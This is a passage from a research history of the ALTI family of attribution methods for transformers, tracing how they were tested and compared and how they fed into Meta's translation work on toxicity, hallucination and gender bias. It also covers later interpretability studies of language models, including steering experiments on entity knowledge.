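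The researchers tested this on GPT-2 and other language models, using sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if that word has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. ALTI-Logit did well when the relevant word was far from the predicted one. For GPT-2 Small, on the set where the subject came an average of 16.4 tokens before the verb, it scored 0.566, compared with 0.433 for the best gradient method.

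The claim in the abstract that ALTI-Logit aligned "consistently" better than the baselines is true only of averages over groups of datasets. On the set about the word "even", it scored 0.417, below both the gradient norm (0.785) and random scores (0.599). The researchers recommended using it as a debugging tool alongside other methods.

They also brought part of the method back to translation. Measuring how each source word changes the logit of the correct translation reduced the alignment error on the German-English test to 26.0%, a much larger improvement than ALTI+ achieved.

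### Shortening attention in speech translation

Contribution scores can also help reduce the computation a model needs. Speech inputs are long, and the computation required for self-attention grows with the square of their length. Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, measured which parts of the audio contributed to each position in the encoder. They used the length of the vectors, as Kobayashi had, rather than ALTI's distance. In most layers, the contributions were concentrated around the position itself, which accounted for about 65% of the total.

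They kept full attention in the first three of the twelve encoder layers, where this pattern was weakest, and restricted the other nine to a window around each position. For English-German, the windows ranged from 5 to 21 positions, while the average input had 166. Between 13% and 23% of the contribution in each of these nine layers fell outside the window. When they trained new models with these windows, average BLEU over five runs was almost unchanged, at 22.49 against 22.53 for German, 27.46 against 27.49 for Spanish and 22.97 against 22.98 for Italian.

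This is good evidence that the distant attention was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the scores correctly described the original model, because the new models could learn to work without distant context. Restricting attention in the original model, without retraining it, would have tested the scores more directly.

### How faithful are the scores?

The evidence for ALTI's faithfulness comes mainly from deleting words, which produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. If half the words of a review are missing, the model's confidence may drop because the remaining text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. Every method in the comparison faced this problem, so ALTI's lead is still some evidence of its faithfulness, but some methods may leave stranger text than others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*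 (2026) adds that the scale and density of a method's scores can also affect such evaluations.

Another weakness is that ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks, which hold most of an encoder layer's parameters. These don't move information between tokens, but they can strengthen or erase information a token has already received. If attention passed gender information from "her" to "doctor" and the feed-forward network then removed it, ALTI would still show a contribution from "her". Ferrando and colleagues tried including the normalisation step after the feed-forward network, though not the network itself, and found a negligible effect.

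*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) proposed Value Zeroing, a method that accounts for the whole layer. It sets one token's value vector to zero, runs the rest of the layer as usual and measures how much the other tokens' output vectors change. The token keeps its query and key, so the layer's attention weights stay the same, whereas deleting the token from the input would change them.

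They compared the methods on BERT with sentences testing grammatical agreement. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and correlated these drops with each method's scores. Value Zeroing had a correlation of 0.26 on the original BERT and 0.31 on a version trained on the task, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI.

Value Zeroing did better, but neither correlation is high. The test also relies on blanking out input words, which the same researchers considered an unreliable way to study how tokens mix. They acknowledged that no gold standard exists. Their results for individual layers are more damaging to ALTI. They trained classifiers to read grammatical number from each layer's vectors, then checked whether each method scored the relevant word higher in the layers where the classifiers did well. For the original BERT, the correlation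 was 0.65 for Value Zeroing and −0.01 for ALTI's single-layer scores. Those scores are therefore a poor guide to where in the network a word has its effect, even if ALTI's combined scores are useful.

### ALTI in recent comparisons

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative recent comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They left out plain ALTI, noting that it doesn't explain a specific prediction and citing earlier evidence that such methods do worse. They tested ALTI-Logit against layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at every step, including the feed-forward networks. A newer version, AttnLRP, also assigns some of the credit to the queries and keys that determine the attention weights.

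The test used about 29,000 samples in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 |

ALTI-Logit clearly did best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP on the newer Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward networks' contributions back to the input, but that is also true on GPT-2, so it can't be the whole explanation. Arras's team also had to adapt ALTI-Logit to Llama themselves, and two of them had helped develop AttnLRP, so an independent replication would be useful.

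They also found a mistake in the UPC group's 2023 verb test, which had treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one even when the verb belonged to another. Correcting the data raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Newer studies mostly use methods other than ALTI. *DePass* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with gradients and attention, but not with ALTI. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports the highest faithfulness for its own method on Llama 3.1 8B, and its baselines include Ferrando's later Information Flow Routes but not ALTI. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to diagnose language model failures, after finding that it did about as well as another LRP variant and better than a gradient method. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (October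 2026) still lists ALTI-Logit with AttnLRP among recent advances.

AttnLRP is therefore a better first choice than ALTI or ALTI-Logit for current language models. This is less clear for encoder-decoder translation, the task ALTI+ was built for, because Arras and colleagues tested only BERT, GPT-2 and Llama.

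## What reached Meta FAIR and research on language models

The ALTI+ preprint appeared in May 2022, soon after Costa-jussà moved to Meta. By October she had applied the method to translations into 164 languages, working with four Meta colleagues and with Ferrando and Escolano, who were still at UPC.

### Toxic words with no source

That study, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), examined added toxicity, meaning toxicity that appears in a translation but not in the source. It can come from mistranslating a harmless word, as when the system turned "gangly" into a Catalan word for "bastard", or from a hallucination, in which the toxic word corresponds to nothing in the source.

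The test sentences came from HolisticBias, a Meta dataset that combines templates such as "I am a [noun phrase]" with 30 nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people. The researchers translated all 472,991 English sentences with NLLB-200, Meta's model for about 200 languages, and searched the output for words on toxicity lists. Between 0% and 5% of translations contained one, depending on the language. The upper limit is partly artificial, because the team had removed languages above 5%, whose lists it considered faulty. Nonsense descriptors caused the most added toxicity (3.0%), followed by those for sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%).

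Native speakers then checked the results in eight output languages. All 1,827 detections in Spanish were correct, but 29 of the 49 in simplified Chinese were false positives. The checkers found few missed cases, at most 2.9% of a sample, but they only looked for other forms of words already on the lists. The lists probably miss much more. When Meta tested them on translated internet comments for *No Language Left Behind* (2022), its report on the NLLB-200 model, they caught 63.6% of the toxic comments in French and an average of 22.8% across the languages with adequate translation quality. Some of the comments they missed may have lost their toxicity in translation.

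The researchers then used ALTI+ to look for causes. For each translated word, they calculated the source sentence's total contribution and took a figure below 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among words that translated a descriptor, 45.6% of the toxic ones were above 40%, compared with 54.8% of the non-toxic ones. The researchers concluded that many toxic words were mistranslations and that hallucination probably accounted for much of the rest.

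The abstract makes the stronger claim that input attributions "explain" toxicity, because the source contribution of toxic and non-toxic words differed significantly in 84% of the languages. But the averages differed only slightly, 40.1% against 40.7%, and with this many sentences even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The 40% threshold is also close to the average for all words (39.0%), so it would make nearly half of the harmless descriptor translations look like hallucinations.

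A combination of two signals worked somewhat better. The team measured how much the translation of a descriptor varied when only the noun changed, using Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

where p_i is the share of the 30 nouns for which the descriptor received translation i. A value above 0.9 requires more than ten different translations. Sentences with such unstable translations and a low source contribution made up 11.0% of the total but 22.3% of the toxic cases, and 20 languages held out from the analysis gave almost the same figures. The pattern is therefore real, but of little use for detection: only 0.60% of the flagged translations had a toxic word for the descriptor, compared with 0.30% overall. Costa-jussà and colleagues made no claim that it was a detector.

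Meta had already used ALTI+ in the NLLB report in July, but only on four example sentences. The source sentence contributed 0.35 and 0.20 to two hallucinated insults, 0.68 to a mistranslated word and 0.77 to a correctly translated "Nazis". The examples illustrate the idea well but don't test it. The filter that removed suspicious sentence pairs from the training data counted words from the toxicity lists and didn't use ALTI+.

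Escolano and Costa-jussà returned to the subject with Javier García Gilabert in *ReSeTOX* (2023), a method that adjusts the model's attention and repeats the search when a toxic word appears in the output. Using ALTI+, they found that in languages with little training data, ReSeTOX removed more toxicity where the source contribution was low (a correlation of −0.39). In languages with more data, there was almost no relationship (−0.07).

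### Detecting hallucinations

The UPC group had tested ALTI+ only on hallucinations that the group had deliberately provoked. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested it on hallucinations that a model had produced on its own. All four researchers were at Meta, and only Costa-jussà came from the UPC group.

They used 3,415 German-English translations that other researchers had flagged as suspicious, out of 1.8 million, and annotated by hand. Of these, 323 were hallucinations, including "fully detached" ones, in which nothing in the translation came from the source. For each translation, they averaged the source's contribution over all the output words and treated a low average as a sign of possible hallucination.

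The simplest competing method used the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own words. The researchers also tested four external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LASER and LaBSE compare the meanings of the source and the translation, and XNLI checks whether each implies the other. The table gives the percentage of warnings that were correct when each method caught 90% of the hallucinations.

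| Method | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LASER | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| LaBSE | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 24.1 | 60.4 |

ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability on the worst errors but slightly less precise on hallucinations as a whole. The lower overall precision may be because ALTI+ averages over the sentence, so a few invented words have little effect on the score if the rest of the translation follows the source. LaBSE was more precise than ALTI+ in both cases, so ALTI+ is most useful for languages that no such external model covers. Every method would probably be less precise on ordinary output, where hallucinations are much rarer than in this selected set.

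Dale's team also used the scores to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence and kept the one with the best score. In a human evaluation of 200 sentences, choosing by ALTI+, COMET-QE or LaBSE cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ and COMET-QE did not differ significantly on this measure, although COMET-QE left fewer errors of other kinds.

This is the best evidence that ALTI+ was useful at Meta. It is weaker as evidence of independent adoption because Costa-jussà was on the team. But the team also included Elena Voita, which strengthens the evidence, since she had helped develop an earlier method for measuring source contributions and the team chose ALTI+ over it to reduce computation. Meta also released an efficient implementation of ALTI+ in its public translation toolkit, stopes.

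### Gender tests at FAIR

Gender research at Meta included *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), whose nine authors all worked there. For the paper, professional translators put 325 HolisticBias sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where a language required them. The English sentences usually leave the person's gender open, whereas WinoMT's sentences specify it with a pronoun.

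They tested NLLB-200 on 26 of the languages, using spBLEU, a version of BLEU that divides text into tokens the same way in every language. Translations from English scored on average more than 8 points higher against the masculine reference than against the feminine one. The gap was 26.4 points for Arabic and 22.6 for Spanish. Since a masculine translation of "I'm an alcoholic" isn't wrong, the gap measures the system's default gender, not its error rate. The default was strong, as accepting either gender raised the average score by only 0.7 points over accepting the masculine alone. Some of the exceptions followed stereotypes, such as a feminine translation of "I'm a homemaker".

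Translation into English is a better test of whether quality differs by gender. "Soy amo de casa" and "Soy ama de casa" should both become "I'm a homemaker", but translations of masculine sentences scored 3.8 points higher on average.

This work uses no bias method from UPC. The templates came from Meta's HolisticBias, and the scoring compares whole translations, so it doesn't need WinoMT's word matching or a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors. The researchers also compared sentence embeddings and found that masculine translations were usually closer to the neutral English. Basta had asked a similar question about embeddings, but the researchers measured similarity between sentences rather than a gender direction. They cited WinoMT and a 2022 paper by Costa-jussà among resources too limited for testing translation across many languages.

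One possible indirect link to the UPC group is ALTI+. Of the 118 descriptors, the team chose 44 because they had produced the most toxicity in NLLB's translations and 45 because their translations were unstable. If the team measured instability as the toxicity study did, the choice of test sentences depended partly on ALTI+, because that study used it to find which translated word corresponded to each descriptor.

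In 2024, Basta organised the shared task with Costa-jussà, Pierre Andrews of Meta and others. The task, an open competition on common data, used Multilingual HolisticBias to test how well translation systems handle changes of gender. It continued Basta's collaboration with Costa-jussà, but the data came from Meta rather than from Basta.

Meta also used the dataset in *SeamlessM4T* (2023), its report on a system for translating speech and text, and added a spoken version. The UPC group had already recorded WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT, so Costa-jussà may well have brought the idea with her. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues presented the first eight languages of a larger successor in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2025) at the gender bias workshop. They left sentences like "I am a wealthy person" out of the gender test because, as they had explained in the 2024 preprint, the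 natural Spanish translation, "Soy una persona rica", is grammatically feminine whatever the speaker's gender. Counting it as a feminine choice would distort the results.

### Finding paths through a language model

Ferrando and Voita applied ALTI's contribution measure to language models. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) represents a model's computation as a graph. Each node is a token's vector at some layer, and each connection is an operation that passes information on, such as an attention head or a feed-forward network. Their program starts at the final prediction and works backwards. At each node, it scores the incoming connections by how close their vectors are to the node's total, using ALTI's Manhattan distance, and keeps only those that score above a threshold. The remaining connections form a small set of routes from the input to the prediction.

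Ferrando and Voita's method requires a single forward pass, or one ordinary run of the model. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces internal values from one run with values from another and checks whether the output changes. It requires many runs and carefully matched pairs of sentences, whereas their method can analyse any text. In Llama 2, they found attention heads that mattered for almost every prediction, including some that attend to the previous token and some that join pieces of a word. Other components mattered mainly for code or for text in particular languages.

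The method is fast, but it gives weaker evidence than patching, which intervenes in the model. A large contribution score doesn't prove that removing the route would change the prediction, so the method is most useful for deciding where to intervene. Its formula explicitly reuses ALTI, but this was again the work of one of ALTI's inventors. The 2026 study of layer-wise target propagation used Information Flow Routes as a baseline, which is limited evidence that researchers outside that group use the method.

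Voita, Ferrando and two colleagues built the method into the *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), an open-source program that displays the routes. A user can select a step and see which attention heads or neurons contributed to it, then examine what those components tend to do. The tool hides unimportant components, which matters because a large model can have thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons.

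### One signal for two languages

Costa-jussà continued to work with Ferrando on language models. They wrote *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) with Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen. It explains the main interpretability techniques, from input attribution to causal interventions, and surveys the mechanisms that researchers had found with them. It places the UPC methods within the wider field but does not test them further.

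In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, matches verbs to their subjects in number, as with "has" and "have", and whether it does so in the same way in English and Spanish. In both languages, one attention head was mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A small group of neurons in the last feed-forward networks then used that signal to favour the right form.

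The signal was a direction in the model's vector space, and it was nearly the same in both languages. To test whether it affected the model's predictions, they took the direction from English sentences and used it to change the vectors in Spanish ones. The predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. The group's study of gender and translation architecture lacked this sort of causal test. But the test covers a simple grammatical choice in one family of models, so it doesn't show that gender works the same way.

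### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando did his most influential work on language models outside the UPC group. He wrote *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) with Oscar Balcells Obeso, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, his mentor in the MATS programme. They investigated why a model sometimes answers questions about an obscure person with made-up facts and sometimes with "I don't know".

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

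x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

Here b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction, and most of the strengths a_i are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Then they looked for directions that were active on many names in one group and few in the other. Some directions were active on known names of all four types, and others on unknown ones.

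To test whether the directions affected the model's behavior, they added a chosen direction to its vectors while it was answering. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat model refuse questions about entities it knew. Adding the "known" direction made it invent answers about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders had learned their directions from the base model, before chat training, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing signal. The "unknown" direction also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt.

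The clearest later support came from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline such questions by default, and that signals for familiar names suppressed this tendency. When a name was familiar but the model lacked the relevant fact, the suppression could lead to an invented answer. The paper described this as reproducing Ferrando's findings in a different model and adding detail about the mechanism. None of ALTI's inventors was on the team, so this is stronger evidence of influence than Meta's use of ALTI+, but the influence comes from the work with Nanda. Citations alone are weaker evidence. For example, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) cites both the paper with Nanda and Information Flow Routes.

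Doubts about sparse autoencoders have grown since, including among some of the same researchers. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team including Nanda and Rajamanoharan reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and said it would give the technique lower priority. This criticism doesn't undermine the steering results, because researchers can test whether adding a direction changes the answer regardless of how they found it. It is less certain that they needed an autoencoder to find the direction, or that it represents exactly "knows this entity", since a model might have a similar signal for names that are merely common.

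Ferrando's interest in hallucination may date from his time in Barcelona, since the ALTI+ experiments also examined it. The later method doesn't depend on ALTI, however. ALTI+ measures how much a translation draws on its source, and a question about an athlete has no source text containing the answer, so the later method had to detect the model's own knowledge.

### Omnilingual MT

Three former UPC researchers worked together again on Omnilingual MT, which Meta released on 17 March 2026. Alastruey and Tsiamas were core contributors, and Costa-jussà was joint technical lead. Alastruey and colleagues still tested for added toxicity, but they replaced word lists with OmniTOX, a small classifier that uses a sentence's embedding to estimate whether the sentence is toxic. Charles-Eric Saint-James developed OmniTOX, and the credits list Costa-jussà as a main driver of the project.

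The team evaluated OmniTOX on 30 languages. Its average ROC AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor. ROC AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence receives a higher score than a non-toxic one. OmniTOX's performance on the other 1,570 or so languages it is meant to cover is unknown.

Added toxicity is the difference between the classifier's raw scores for the translation and the source, after subtracting each language's average score on clean text:

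Δ = (z_translation − μ_translation) − (z_source − μ_source)

The team flagged a translation if Δ exceeded a threshold and the estimated probability of toxicity was above 20%. Across 207 languages, it flagged 0.69% of translations into English by the encoder-decoder model and 0.52% by the model without a separate encoder. For translations from English, the figures were 0.04% and 0.06%.

These low rates offer limited reassurance because the test sentences were professionally written and free of toxicity. The 2022 study had found that such text seldom causes the problem. Translating ordinary sentences into Kinyarwanda had produced four confirmed toxic items, compared with 4,951 from the much larger HolisticBias set. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and suggested Tan's dataset for future tests.

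The toxicity analysis doesn't use ALTI+ or any other attribution method, so it can count suspicious translations but can't separate hallucinations from mistranslations. The report's table of contents also lists no section on input attribution or gender bias evaluation.
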